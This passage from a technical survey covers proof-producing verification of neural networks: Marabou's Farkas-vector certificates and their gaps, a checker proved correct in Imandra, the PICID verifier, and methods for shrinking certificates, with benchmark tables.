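The paper reports that checking was shorter than solving "by a factor of 66.5% on average", which could mean that checking took about a third of the solving time or about two thirds. Later measurements fit the first reading better. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports averages of 266 seconds for solving and 66 seconds for checking, using the certificate-producing Marabou on the same benchmark. The comparison is rough because the 266 seconds also covers queries with the answer SAT. On either reading, checking a certificate was faster than solving the query again but still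 took a substantial fraction of the solving time.

### What the certificates left out

The most serious gap in 2022 was preprocessing, the simplification of a query before the search begins. Marabou preprocessed queries during the tests but produced no proof of these steps. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a preprocessing stage that repeatedly tightens the bounds of all variables, replaces a ReLU with a linear equation when the bounds determine whether the neuron is active, merges variables that must be equal, and removes constant ones. The proof tree starts from the simplified query, so if a preprocessing error made a bound too tight and excluded a real violation, the certificate could be valid for that query even though the UNSAT answer was false for the original.

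Preprocessing would solve the running example with the same interval calculation as the hand proof, leaving nothing to record in a proof tree.

Turning off the unsupported bound-tightening components had a different effect. It left no gap in the certificates but made the verifier slower.

The checker had its own weaknesses. It is a C++ program inside Marabou and, as Cordeiro and colleagues note, it uses floating-point arithmetic. Avoiding division makes large errors less likely, but additions and multiplications are still rounded. If the true maximum of a combined expression is slightly above zero, rounding can make the computed maximum negative, and the checker then accepts a leaf it should reject. The 2022 experiment could not have revealed such a mistake, because cvc5 examined only the rejected leaves. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues later used the theorem prover Imandra to write a separate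 checker with exact arithmetic and prove it correct.

### What Marabou certifies now

Marabou no longer adds equations when it splits a ReLU into cases. Instead, it gives every ReLU a variable a = f − b, which is never negative. The active case is b ≥ 0 and a ≤ 0, and the inactive case is b ≤ 0 and f ≤ 0, so a split changes only bounds. In the active leaf of the running example, the equation f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 replaces f2 − b2 = 0, and the sum becomes y + 2·f1 − a2 = 0. The left side is still at least 0.25, because a2 cannot be positive. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding new equations cut the running time of Marabou's Simplex solver by more than half. The change also gives all Farkas vectors in a tree the same length.

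The certificates cover more activation functions than they did in 2022. Experiments in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* include a network with max-pooling, which outputs the largest of several values, and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of replacing them with zero. Both are piecewise linear, so a verifier can still split them into linear cases. The proof trees do not cover curved functions such as the sigmoid, which cannot be split this way.

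Marabou still cannot produce certificates in all its modes. In 2024, Wu and colleagues wrote that proof production worked with only some of Marabou's features, which did not include parallel solving. Isac (2026) reports in the tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* that it still does not work in the mode that divides a query among several workers. Users have to turn certificates on with an option.

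A larger restriction is that the proof trees do not cover bound propagation through the whole network. Marabou normally propagates linear bounds this way at each new node of the search, which often closes a case early. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues describe the same gap in proof-producing verifiers generally, which lack certificates for the methods that let verifiers handle realistic networks.

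The most advanced version of the method is *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025), a separate verifier that combines an extended Marabou with CaDiCaL, a solver for propositional logic. CaDiCaL runs the search over case splits, while Marabou solves the linear constraints and picks the neuron for each new split. Whenever Marabou closes a case, PICID uses the Farkas vector to find which case splits the contradiction depends on. For example, if it depends only on neurons 3 and 8 being active, then those two can never be active together, and CaDiCaL can exclude that combination from the rest of the search. The certificates therefore also speed up the verifier. On UNSAT queries that both tools solved, PICID was on average 2.3 to 5 times as fast as the version of Marabou that writes certificates in the same format.

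PICID writes its certificates in Alethe, a standard proof format for SMT solvers, so a checker written by someone other than Marabou's developers can read them. An Alethe proof needs a multiplier for every bound as well as for every equation. PICID computes these multipliers from the Farkas vector in exact arithmetic. For the inactive leaf in the running example, the Farkas vector gives −y + f2, which the equation fixes at zero. The bounds ensure that y − 0.25 and −f2 are not negative. The three expressions therefore cannot have a negative sum, but they add up to −0.25, which is a contradiction. The checker, Carcara, also uses exact arithmetic. Nobody has formally verified Carcara, but it has much less code than PICID.

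If a Farkas vector fails a test before PICID writes it down, PICID marks that step as a hole, meaning it is unproved and needs another solver. The table shows the results without parallel solving on four benchmarks: ACAS Xu, control-system networks (CERSYVE), language-processing networks (SafeNLP) and classifiers of handwritten digits (MNIST_FC). For the digit classifiers, Isac and colleagues split every robustness query into nine, one for each wrong class.

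| Benchmark | UNSAT answers | Accepted | Accepted except for holes | Rejected | No certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 95 | 94 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| CERSYVE | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| SafeNLP | 246 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 46 |
| MNIST_FC | 209 | 201 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

Carcara fully accepted 500 of the 504 certificates, but the exceptions matter. On one CERSYVE query, PICID answered UNSAT although a violation exists, and the certificate had holes at the steps that could have hidden the violation. In 2022, every rejected leaf had turned out to be a harmless numerical error, but the CERSYVE case shows that users cannot assume this. If a certificate has a hole, the answer remains unproved until another solver closes the hole.

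PICID uses Marabou's preprocessing, which still produces no proofs. Preprocessing alone settled 54 of the 558 UNSAT queries (last column of the table), so almost a tenth of the UNSAT answers have no certificate. For the other 504, the certificate starts from the preprocessed query, as in 2022.

PICID can also solve in parallel and combine the workers' proofs into one certificate. With 16 processor cores, it answered UNSAT on 110 ACAS Xu queries instead of 95, but Carcara ran out of time or memory on 11 of the certificates. Even without parallel solving, Carcara took an average of 503 seconds to check an ACAS Xu certificate, compared with the 631 seconds PICID took to solve the query. PICID supports only ReLU activation functions so far. It also does not propagate bounds through the whole network, so it cannot handle networks as large as the leading verifiers can.

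## Checking Marabou's certificates in the Imandra theorem prover

Marabou's C++ checker rounds numbers, and its code has not been proved correct. Remi Desmartin, Omri Isac, Grant Passmore, Ekaterina Komendantskaya, Kathrin Stark and Guy Katz wrote an alternative checker in Imandra, a theorem prover whose language is a subset of the programming language OCaml. They used Imandra to prove that whenever this checker accepts a certificate, the query has no solution.

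Desmartin, Isac and colleagues presented a working checker in *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023). They stated what they wanted to prove about it, but had so far proved only supporting facts of linear algebra. In May 2024 they published a preprint and released the code as *Imarabou*. The peer-reviewed paper, *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, followed in 2025 and contains a complete soundness proof.

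### Program and proof in one language

A theorem in Imandra is a function that returns true or false, and proving it means showing that it returns true for all inputs. The checker is a function in the same language, so a theorem can be about the code that runs. People often prove a theorem about a simplified model of a program instead, and then run a different program.

Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues (2020), in *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)*, explain the rules that keep Imandra's logic consistent. Imandra accepts a function only after proving that it always terminates. Without this rule, a user could define f(x) = f(x) + 1 and derive 0 = 1. Imandra also uses the termination proof to build induction arguments that follow the function's recursive calls. Such arguments suit a checker that calls itself on each branch of a proof tree.

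Real numbers in Imandra are exact. The checker stores them as fractions of integers of any size, using the OCaml library Zarith, so it never rounds.

### The soundness theorem

A, l and u again stand for the equations and bounds of a query. Let C be the list of its ReLU functions and T a proof tree. The theorem states that if check_tree(A, u, l, C, T) returns true, then no vector s satisfies all of these conditions:

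- A·s = 0
- l ≤ s ≤ u
- s_f = max(s_b, 0) for every ReLU in C with input variable b and output variable f

If some allowed input violated the property, the values of all the neurons on that input would form such a vector. An accepted certificate therefore rules out every violating input, provided the query describes the network correctly. The theorem holds for every tree, including one from a faulty verifier or a dishonest supplier. It does not guarantee that the checker accepts every correct certificate.

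The Imandra version also requires the data to have the right shape. For example, the two lists of bounds must each have one entry per variable. The function valid_proof runs check_tree together with these structural checks.

### Why an accepted leaf has no solution

At a leaf, the checker's soundness depends only on the easier half of the Farkas lemma from the previous section, which is that a leaf with a valid Farkas vector has no solution. The other half, that every unsolvable leaf has such a vector, matters only for the verifier, which has to find one.

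Desmartin and colleagues state the lemma for polynomials of degree one instead of matrices, which makes it easier for Imandra to prove automatically. Each equation becomes p = 0, each upper bound becomes u − x ≥ 0, and each lower bound becomes x − l ≥ 0. The checker multiplies each equation by its entry in the Farkas vector and adds the results. It then cancels each remaining variable by adding a nonnegative multiple of one of that variable's bounds. At any solution, the equations contribute zero and the bounds contribute zero or more, so the sum cannot be negative. If all the variables cancel and a negative constant remains, no solution exists.

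In the active leaf of the running example, the Farkas vector gives the sum −y − 2·f1 + a2. The checker adds y − 0.25 for the lower bound on y, 2·f1 for the lower bound on f1, and −a2 for the upper bound on a2. The variables cancel, leaving −0.25.

The Farkas vector doesn't have to be exact. Suppose Marabou's rounding had turned the multiplier of f2 − b2 − a2 = 0 from −1 into −0.999999. The sum would then contain small multiples of f2 and b2, which the checker would also cancel with bounds. If f2 is at most 10, the constant becomes −0.24999, which is still negative, so the leaf is proved. An exact checker can accept vectors that a verifier computed in floating point, as long as the errors are small enough that the constant stays negative.

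The Imandra proof of this half of the lemma takes nearly 200 lines, including its supporting lemmas. A further theorem connects the polynomials to the matrix and bounds in Marabou's certificate. This connection is obvious on paper but took more work in Imandra, because some functions pick out the i-th entry of a list while others go through the list one element at a time, and this required a proof that the two agree.

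### Why the splits cover everything

For an inner node, the proof has to show that every solution of the parent query also solves at least one child query. So if neither child query has a solution, the parent has none.

For a ReLU with input b, output f and difference a = f − b, any solution in which b is negative has f = 0 and lies within the bounds of the inactive child. In any other solution, f equals b, so a is 0 and the solution lies within the bounds of the active child. The Imandra proof must treat each entry of the bound lists separately, with one case for each variable that the split changes and another for all the rest. The argument also requires b, f and a to be three different variables.

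The checker confirms that the split belongs to a ReLU in C. Otherwise, a certificate could treat two unrelated variables as the input and output of a ReLU, and the two children would leave out part of the query. The 2025 checker also supports splits on a single variable, with x ≤ k in one child and x ≥ k in the other. These splits need no such check because every value of x satisfies at least one of the two bounds.

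The full theorem follows by induction over the tree, with the leaf argument as the base case and the split argument as the inductive step from children to parent. Imandra derives the induction scheme from the definition of check_tree, but the user has to supply a lemma stating that the data still has the right shape after each split.

### What changed between 2023 and 2025

The 2023 checker added the equation f = b to the matrix whenever it entered the active case of a ReLU. The 2025 checker follows the newer form of Marabou's certificates, in which a split changes only bounds. So A, C and the length of every list stay the same throughout the tree, and the proof about splits only has to cover the bounds.

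The leaf test has also changed since 2023, when the checker computed the largest value the combined expression could take, as the C++ checker does. The Imandra checker now builds the polynomial described above. Both tests compare the same number with zero, but the polynomial form matches the lemma that Imandra can prove.

The checker uses plain lists instead of a faster data structure because Imandra already has proved facts about lists. However, two lists can differ in length. In the 2023 code, the function that sums the terms of a row returned the sum so far if one list ended early, so a missing bound could have left terms out of the sum unnoticed. The soundness theorem rules this out with conditions on the shape of the data.

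The soundness theorem's largest omission is the lemmas that tighten bounds with ReLU rules. Desmartin and colleagues have implemented the checks for these lemmas in Imandra, but the theorem does not cover them. The version of the checking function printed in the 2025 paper reads the lemmas from the tree and ignores them. This is safe, but the check will usually fail at a leaf that depends on a tightened bound. A proof for the lemmas would have to show that each new bound keeps every solution of the query. The individual rules are simple, so the hard part is probably connecting them to the rest of the Imandra code.

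The 2023 version had an optional mode that used the new bounds without checking them. This mode was faster, but a wrong lemma from the verifier could make the checker accept an invalid certificate, so anyone using it had to trust part of the verifier.

### The 2025 tests

Desmartin and colleagues tested the checker on two sets of queries, one about a network that predicts whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide and the other about a network that steers a robot. They ran Marabou without the unsupported lemmas. It produced 506 certificates, and they checked the 456 that were smaller than 5 MB. The times are averages per query.

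| Benchmark | ReLU neurons | Certificates checked | Marabou, solving | C++ checker | Imandra checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 137 | 276 | 5.40 s | 0.003 s | 24.64 s |
| Robot navigation | 32 | 180 | 5.62 s | 0.03 s | 26.72 s |

Both checkers accepted all 456 certificates. In 2023 the authors planned to look for cases where the C++ checker fails because of rounding and the exact one does not, but this test contains none. So far, the new checker gives users the proof but has not corrected any answers.

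The paper's slowdown of 4.56 to 4.76 times is relative to the time Marabou needed to solve the query. Checking a certificate in Imandra therefore took longer than solving the query, even though checking needs no search. Imandra was roughly 900 times slower than the C++ checker on the robot queries and 8,000 times slower on the collision queries. The networks in these tests were also tiny.

### Where the time goes

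Desmartin and colleagues suspect that exact arithmetic and the use of lists cause most of the delay, but leave a detailed analysis to future work. They also suggest that Imandra's checking time may be proportional to Marabou's solving time, though the evidence is weak because it comes from two benchmarks with almost equal solving times. Imandra took about the same time on both, while the C++ checker took ten times as long on one as on the other. This could also happen if Imandra spent much of its time on work unrelated to the arithmetic, such as reading and converting the file.

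The 2023 paper reports times for several configurations of the Imandra checker on five ACAS Xu queries. The checker stored vectors either as lists or in a sparse form, which keeps the entries in a search tree and can skip the zeros. It ran both with and without checking the lemmas, whereas the C++ checker always checked them. The table gives the times in seconds.

| Network and property | C++ | Lists, lemmas unchecked | Lists, lemmas checked | Sparse, lemmas unchecked | Sparse, lemmas checked |
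|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 9), property 3 | 5 | 167 | 878 | 15 | 4,785 |
| (2, 9), property 4 | 6 | 207 | 1,020 | 11 | 8,818 |
| (3, 7), property 3 | 11 | 300 | 1,494 | 25 | 1,639 |
| (5, 7), property 3 | 3 | 58 | 311 | 50 | 12,276 |
| (5, 9), property 3 | 15 | 425 | 2,210 | 31 | 6,265 |

When the Imandra checker stored vectors as lists and checked the full certificate, including lemmas, it was about 150 times slower than the C++ checker, and its longest check took 37 minutes. Checking lemmas took about 80% of the time on every query. Without lemma checks, sparse vectors made the Imandra checker 11 to 18 times faster on four of the five queries. Both versions use exact arithmetic, so the list version must have spent most of its time on those four queries handling lists. With lemma checks, the sparse version was slower than the list version, which suggests that its code for that configuration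 is inefficient.

Exact arithmetic is slower than floating-point arithmetic because fractions grow as they are multiplied. The double-precision number closest to 0.1 is exactly 3602879701896397 / 2^55. Its numerator has 16 digits, the numerator of its square has 32, and that of its cube has 47. A processor multiplies two double-precision numbers in one instruction, while an exact library has to calculate with all the digits.

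The growth in digits stays limited in certificate checking. A leaf test multiplies an entry of the Farkas vector by a coefficient from the matrix and then by a bound, so no term has more than three factors. Each leaf test starts from the numbers in the file, not from the results of earlier tests. Adding the terms introduces few extra digits as long as all the denominators are powers of the same number, as they are for floating-point values. Running Simplex itself in exact arithmetic would take much more computation, because it divides repeatedly and uses each result in later steps.

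Certificates with fewer nonzero multipliers would also take less work to check. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) proves that an unsolvable system of linear constraints in d dimensions always has a certificate with rational multipliers, at most d + 1 of them nonzero.

### What remains trusted

The soundness theorem removes the checker's algorithm from the list of things a user must take on trust. The following remain:

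- **Imandra itself.** Its simplifier and induction engine have to be correct, and so does Z3, an SMT solver that Imandra calls for some formulas. Passmore and colleagues describe a design in which a server, usually in the cloud, does all the reasoning. They mention no small core that rechecks each step.
- **The route from the proved function to the running program.** Users can run the checker inside Imandra as an ordinary program, or extract it to OCaml and compile it. The second route relies on the extraction tool and the OCaml compiler, and both rely on Zarith and the hardware.
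- **The reader of the certificate file.** Marabou writes its certificate as a JSON file, a common text format, and the file contains the query as well as the proof tree. If the program that writes the file rounds a weight, or the one that reads it misplaces an entry, the checker may accept a valid proof about different numbers.
- **The wording of the theorem.** Someone has to read the Imandra definitions of a query and a solution and confirm that they mean what they should.
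- **The query at the root.** It has to represent the network and the property, and Marabou's uncertified preprocessing must not have removed a violation.

The scripts in the 2025 paper use the notation of ImandraX, the successor to the original prover. According to documentation from Imandra, the company that develops both, ImandraX proves all statements in parallel and assumes in each proof that the earlier lemmas hold. Anyone who reruns the soundness proof therefore has to confirm that every lemma passed, not just the final theorem.

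### Using the certificates in other theorem provers

A result about a network is often one step in a proof about a larger system. In *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that a network steers along a straight road in a crosswind. They prove that the car never leaves the road if the wind shifts by at most 1 per time step and the sensor is never off by more than 0.25. The proof needs one fact about the network, that |output + 2·x0 − x1| is below 1.25 whenever the current sensor reading x0 and the previous reading x1 both lie between −3.25 and 3.25.

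Daggitt and colleagues carried out this proof in Agda, Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra. The tool Vehicle turns the fact about the network into queries for Marabou and into a statement that the theorem prover accepts without proof. In Agda and Rocq, the prover can use Vehicle to check that a stored Marabou result exists and, by comparing hashes (short fingerprints of the file), that the network file hasn't changed since. The Isabelle/HOL and Imandra versions don't have this check. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle becomes part of the trusted base. Marabou does too, as long as the stored result is only its answer.

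Each theorem prover would need its own certificate checker, proved correct, to replace that trust with certificates. Desmartin and colleagues expect that others could repeat their work in Isabelle/HOL, Rocq, Lean and similar systems, some of which already have proofs of the Farkas lemma.

The prover would also have to turn an accepted certificate into a theorem about one particular query, which Imandra does not do at present. The soundness theorem applies only if the checker accepts, and the evidence that it did comes from running a program outside the logic. According to the instructions for *Imarabou*, the checker cannot run on a specific certificate in Imandra's logic mode and never should, because that mode is for reasoning about the algorithm in general. Another prover would have to either evaluate the checker inside its logic, on megabytes of fractions, or accept the output of a compiled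 program. Isabelle and Rocq can already check proofs from SMT solvers, so the general approach has precedents.

The translation from Vehicle specifications to Marabou queries would also need a proof. For example, the car's property fails if the expression is at least 1.25 or at most −1.25, so Marabou has to return UNSAT for both cases, and the prover needs a proof that the two cases cover every violation. Desmartin and colleagues plan to prove the translation correct and so extend their soundness theorem to Vehicle specifications.

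The network itself is the hardest part to represent in the prover. Daggitt and colleagues consider it impractical to represent realistic networks in a theorem prover of this kind. The machine-learning library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, whereas earlier attempts in Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra supported only three and struggled with larger networks. Without the network, a prover can establish that the equations in a certificate have no solution, but not that they are the equations of the network in the file.

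## How large Marabou's certificates become, and how they are shortened

A Marabou certificate consists mostly of Farkas vectors, one for each leaf of the proof tree and one for each lemma. Each vector has one entry per row of the matrix A, so the certificate's size in bytes is roughly the total number of leaves and lemmas, times the number of rows, times the bytes per entry.

### Estimating the size

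The 2022 experiment on ACAS Xu produced 1.46 million leaves for 113 queries, or about 12,900 per query. A full tree, in which every path splits on the same k neurons, has 2^k leaves, so the average was below the 16,384 leaves of a full tree over 14 neurons. A full tree over all 300 neurons in an ACAS Xu network would have about 2 × 10^90 leaves, so Marabou avoided nearly all the possible splits.

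For a rough estimate, suppose each vector has 300 numbers of 8 bytes each. A leaf then takes 2,400 bytes, and the leaves of an average query take about 31 MB. The leaves of a full tree over 30 neurons would take 2.6 TB.

The figure of 300 is low for the current version of Marabou. The matrix A has one row for each weighted sum and one for each equation a = f − b, so an ACAS Xu network with 300 hidden neurons and five outputs needs 605 rows, which doubles the estimate to about 63 MB. The figure of 8 bytes is also approximate, because Marabou writes its certificates as text, where numbers with many digits take more space and zeros take less.

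For a network with 100,000 neurons and the same 12,900 leaves, the leaves would take about 10 GB with one row per neuron, or 21 GB with two. A network of that size would probably need many more splits, and so even more space. Memory during the search would be a bigger problem. Marabou keeps two vectors for every variable to justify its current bounds. With three variables and two rows per neuron, these vectors would hold 1.2 × 10^11 numbers and take almost a terabyte before Marabou closed its first leaf. The same calculation gives 9 MB for ACAS Xu. Storing only the nonzero entries would reduce all these figures by an amount that depends on the network.

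### Measured sizes

In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues measure a certificate's size by its number of vectors, counting both leaves and lemmas. ACAS Xu certificates averaged 302,021 vectors, about 23 times the number of leaves per query in the 2022 experiment. At 605 numbers per vector, the average certificate takes up roughly 1.5 GB.

Most of these vectors belong to lemmas. Isac and colleagues could remove 82% of the vectors without removing any leaves. The average excludes the largest certificates because it covers only the 82 UNSAT queries that every tested version of Marabou solved. The original version exceeded the 16 GB memory limit on 57 of the 180 queries.

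Certificates without lemmas are much smaller. In the 2025 Imandra tests, about nine in ten of them were under 5 MB, though the networks were also tiny.

### Finding the lemmas that nothing uses

Marabou stores a lemma as soon as a ReLU rule tightens a bound, although the final contradiction may never use it. In the running example, it could learn three lemmas at the root:

1. Equation 1 gives b1 ≤ 4, so f1 ≤ 4.
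2. Equation 1 gives b1 ≥ 1, so f1 ≥ 1.
3. Equation 2 and lemma 2 give b2 ≤ −2, so f2 ≤ 0.

The root is then contradictory, because equation 3 requires −y + f2 to be zero, while y is at least 0.25 and f2 is at most 0.

Isac and colleagues find the unused lemmas by working backwards from the contradiction. The Farkas vector gives the expression −y + f2. The contradiction uses the lower bound of y, because y has a negative coefficient, and the upper bound of f2. The lower bound of y comes from the query. The upper bound of f2 comes from lemma 3, so lemma 3 has to stay. The vector in lemma 3 uses the lower bound of f1, which comes from lemma 2. Lemma 2 uses only the input bounds, so the analysis ends there without reaching lemma 1, and Marabou can delete lemma 1.

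This dependency analysis is fast because Marabou records which lemma or case split produced each bound and numbers the lemmas in the order it derived them. The analysis traces each lemma back only to earlier ones, so it cannot loop, and it traces each lemma at most once.

Marabou runs the analysis every time it closes a leaf. A lemma applies only at the node where Marabou learned it and at the nodes below it, so once the search has finished that part of the tree, Marabou can delete every lemma there that the analysis did not reach. This saves memory during the search and shortens the finished certificate.

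### Cutting the remaining dependencies

Some of the remaining lemmas are also unnecessary, because a vector often proves a tighter bound than required. Lemma 3 only requires b2 ≤ 0, but its vector proves b2 ≤ −2. Lemma 2 raised the lower bound of f1 from 0 to 1, and f1 has the coefficient −2 in this calculation, so lemma 2 lowers the bound on b2 by exactly 2. Without lemma 2, the same vector still proves b2 ≤ 0, so lemma 2 can be removed too. This leaves the one-lemma certificate described in the section on Marabou.

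A lemma's contribution to a vector is the size of the variable's coefficient times the amount by which the lemma tightened that variable's bound from its value in the original query. At a leaf, the slack is the distance between zero and the largest possible value of the combined expression. Isac and colleagues give two procedures for using up this slack.

The per-vector procedure sorts the lemmas a vector depends on by contribution and removes them, smallest first, as long as the slack allows. Isac and colleagues prove that this leaves that vector with the fewest possible dependencies.

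Using the smallest set of lemmas for each vector does not always give the smallest certificate. Suppose a vector has a slack of 1 and depends on two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6. Either lemma can be removed, but not both, and the per-vector procedure would remove the one that contributes 0.5. If another vector depends on that lemma, both lemmas stay in the certificate. Isac and colleagues therefore made both procedures try to remove only lemmas that are not already in use elsewhere. In this example, the procedures would remove the lemma that contributes 0.6 instead.

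The global procedure instead starts by trying to remove the lemma that depends, directly or indirectly, on the most other lemmas, since removing it may make many of them unnecessary. It repeats this until it can remove nothing more. It does not guarantee the smallest set, because it may use up all the slack on one lemma with a large contribution when it could have removed several with smaller contributions. It also has to trace lemmas that the per-vector procedure would have dropped without tracing.

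### Results of minimization

Isac and colleagues tested the methods on six benchmarks: ACAS Xu, CERSYVE, SafeNLP, a classifier of handwritten digits (CORA), a wine classifier with max-pooling and leaky ReLU (MaxLeaky), and robot-navigation networks. The table gives the average number of vectors per certificate and how much the global procedure changed average solving and checking time.

| Benchmark | Original | Dependency analysis only | Per-vector procedure | Global procedure | Solving time | Checking time |
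|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 59,231 | 52,890 | 53,145 | +8% | −88% |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 60,765 | 51,284 | 51,493 | +20% | −80% |
| CORA | 49,202 | 15,200 | 8,820 | 11,550 | +10% | −78% |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 42,225 | 34,853 | 34,847 | −1% | −29% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 11,982 | 8,017 | 8,027 | +7% | −66% |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 17,136 | 10,119 | 10,063 | +8% | −84% |

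Overall, the paper reports that certificates shrank by 37–82%, checking time fell by 30–88% and solving time rose by 7–20%. Dependency analysis accounts for most of the reduction. Checking time often fell by a larger percentage than the number of vectors did, perhaps because the remaining lemmas have more zeros in their vectors and so take less work to check.

Whether minimization saves time overall depends on how long checking takes. On CORA, checking the original certificates took longer than solving the queries (1,633 seconds compared with 1,278). Dependency analysis alone reduced the total time from 2,911 seconds to 1,719. Both procedures for cutting dependencies made certificates smaller but increased the total time, because they added more solving time than they saved in checking. On CERSYVE, the global procedure saved 11 seconds of checking per UNSAT query but added almost 18 seconds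 of solving per query.

The memory savings mattered more on ACAS Xu. With dependency analysis alone, no query ran out of memory, and the number of UNSAT answers rose from 82 to 107. The per-vector and global procedures gave smaller certificates on the shared queries, but they reached only 104 and 96 UNSAT answers and ran out of memory on 11 and 20 queries, respectively.

These checking times are for Marabou's C++ checker. Minimization could save more time in an exact checker such as the one in Imandra, which takes much longer to check each vector. Isac and colleagues plan to extend a formally verified checker of this kind to support lemmas, then measure the effect of minimization on it.

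### Proving the property on a smaller network

Minimization does not change the length of the vectors. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes shortening them by verifying a smaller network. The method merges neurons in the same layer that have similar bounds, and adds an interval containing their combined effect to the next layer. For example, if three neurons have outputs in [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and feed into the next neuron with weights 1, 1 and −5, the interval [−0.55, −0.45] can replace all three.

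If the smaller network cannot violate the property for any value in these intervals, neither can the original. The certificate needs a proof that the smaller network covers everything the original can do, and an ordinary Marabou proof tree for the smaller network. If Marabou finds a violation that does not occur in the original network, the method undoes some of the merging and tries again. The method saves space only if a small enough network is precise enough to prove the property.

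### How PICID learns clauses from certificates

Minimization also keeps every leaf, so it cannot prevent exponential growth. PICID, the combination of Marabou and CaDiCaL described earlier, can shrink the search tree itself. When a combination of case splits leads to a contradiction, PICID records it in what logic solvers call a clause and excludes it from the rest of the search. Isac and colleagues suggested in 2022 that Farkas vectors could supply clauses for neural network verifiers.

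PICID derives the clause with an extended version of dependency analysis. Whenever Marabou closes a case, PICID does the following:

1. It computes the combined expression from the Farkas vector and looks up where each bound in the contradiction came from.
2. If a bound came from a case split, it adds that split to a list. Bounds from the query need no entry.
3. If a bound came from a lemma, it first checks whether the contradiction can do without that lemma, using the per-vector procedure. It traces the vectors of the remaining lemmas in the same way.
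4. It gives CaDiCaL a clause stating that the splits on the list cannot all hold together.

Suppose that in the running example, PICID first sets neuron 1 to active and then neuron 2 to active. The Farkas vector gives −y − 2·f1 + a2, and the contradiction uses the lower bounds of y and f1 and the upper bound of a2. Only the bound on a2 came from a split, the one on neuron 2, so PICID learns the clause that neuron 2 is never active, regardless of neuron 1. PICID next tries neuron 2 as inactive. The contradiction in −y + f2 again depends only on neuron 2, so the second clause is that neuron 2 is never inactive. The two clauses contradict each other, so the answer is UNSAT. PICID never has to try neuron 1 as inactive, whereas a search without learned clauses could have needed four leaves.

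A simpler method would record the whole path to the leaf. In the example, the first clause would then rule out only the case that Marabou has just closed, where neurons 1 and 2 are both active. In a network with n ReLU neurons, a clause about k of them rules out 2^(n−k) of the 2^n combinations, so each neuron that the analysis removes from a clause doubles the number of combinations it rules out.

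PICID also uses this analysis when there is no contradiction. If Marabou's bounds fix a neuron's state, CaDiCaL may request the earlier splits responsible, and PICID finds them by tracing the lemma that fixed the neuron. PICID chooses the next neuron to split by combining Marabou's scores with a rule from logic solvers that prioritises variables involved in recent contradictions. It writes a lemma to the certificate only after the analysis shows that the proof needs it.

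### Do the clauses pay for the certificates?

Isac and colleagues compared PICID with two versions of Marabou, one that produces its usual certificates and one that writes them in the Alethe format, as PICID does. The table shows average times in seconds, without parallel solving, on UNSAT queries that all the tools solved. The checking times are for Carcara, the independent checker for Alethe certificates.

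| Benchmark | Solving: Marabou, usual format | Solving: Marabou, Alethe | Solving: PICID | Checking: Marabou, Alethe | Checking: PICID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 366 | 522 | 226 | 395 | 114 |
| CERSYVE | 104 | 174 | 64 | 103 | 27 |
| SafeNLP | 60 | 94 | 19 | 62 | 10 |
| MNIST_FC | 290 | 343 | 75 | 8 | 3 |

Writing certificates in Alethe makes Marabou slower, by 18% on MNIST_FC and 67% on CERSYVE. PICID more than offsets this slowdown, running 1.6 to 3.9 times as fast as the version of Marabou with the usual certificates. Carcara also checked PICID's certificates about 3 to 6 times as fast as Marabou's. PICID gave more UNSAT answers on three of the four benchmarks, for example 209 compared with 165 on MNIST_FC.

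Results on SAT queries were mixed. PICID ran at 0.66 to 2.9 times the speed of the Alethe version of Marabou, and on MNIST_FC it found 25 violations, while the Alethe version found 36.

The experiment does not show how much of the speed-up comes from the Farkas vectors, because PICID also differs from Marabou in using CaDiCaL and a different rule for choosing splits. A fairer test would compare PICID with an otherwise identical version that learns clauses from whole paths.

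Verifiers can also learn clauses without producing certificates. *DeepCDCL* (2024) describes a verifier built on Marabou that uses a separate linear-programming solver to find which case splits conflict. This requires solving additional linear programs, whereas PICID reads the conflict from a vector it already has.

Even clauses from whole paths can be useful if a verifier has to answer several related queries. In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) save such clauses from one Marabou run and reuse them in later ones. This is sound if the network is the same and the new query allows no inputs or outputs that the old one excluded. For example, a combination of active neurons that is impossible within 0.05 of an image is also impossible within 0.03. Reusing clauses made Marabou up to 1.9 times as fast on tasks such as finding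 the largest range in which a network is robust. Clauses from Farkas vectors might work better because they are shorter. The vectors would also remain valid, since a narrower query only tightens the bounds.

Parallel solving weakens the advantage because PICID's workers do not share clauses. Several may prove the same fact separately, and the combined certificate contains every copy. With 16 cores, the average solving time for the shared ACAS Xu queries fell from 226 seconds to 128, but the checking time rose from 114 seconds to 288. Isac and colleagues suggest that workers could share clauses together with their proofs.

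The biggest drawback of certificates is that PICID cannot use methods for which it cannot yet write proofs, particularly bound propagation through the whole network. NeuralSAT, which uses such methods, answered UNSAT on 135 ACAS Xu queries, compared with 95 for PICID without parallel solving. On the shared queries, NeuralSAT took an average of 49 seconds and PICID took 226. The learned clauses do not make up for this difference.

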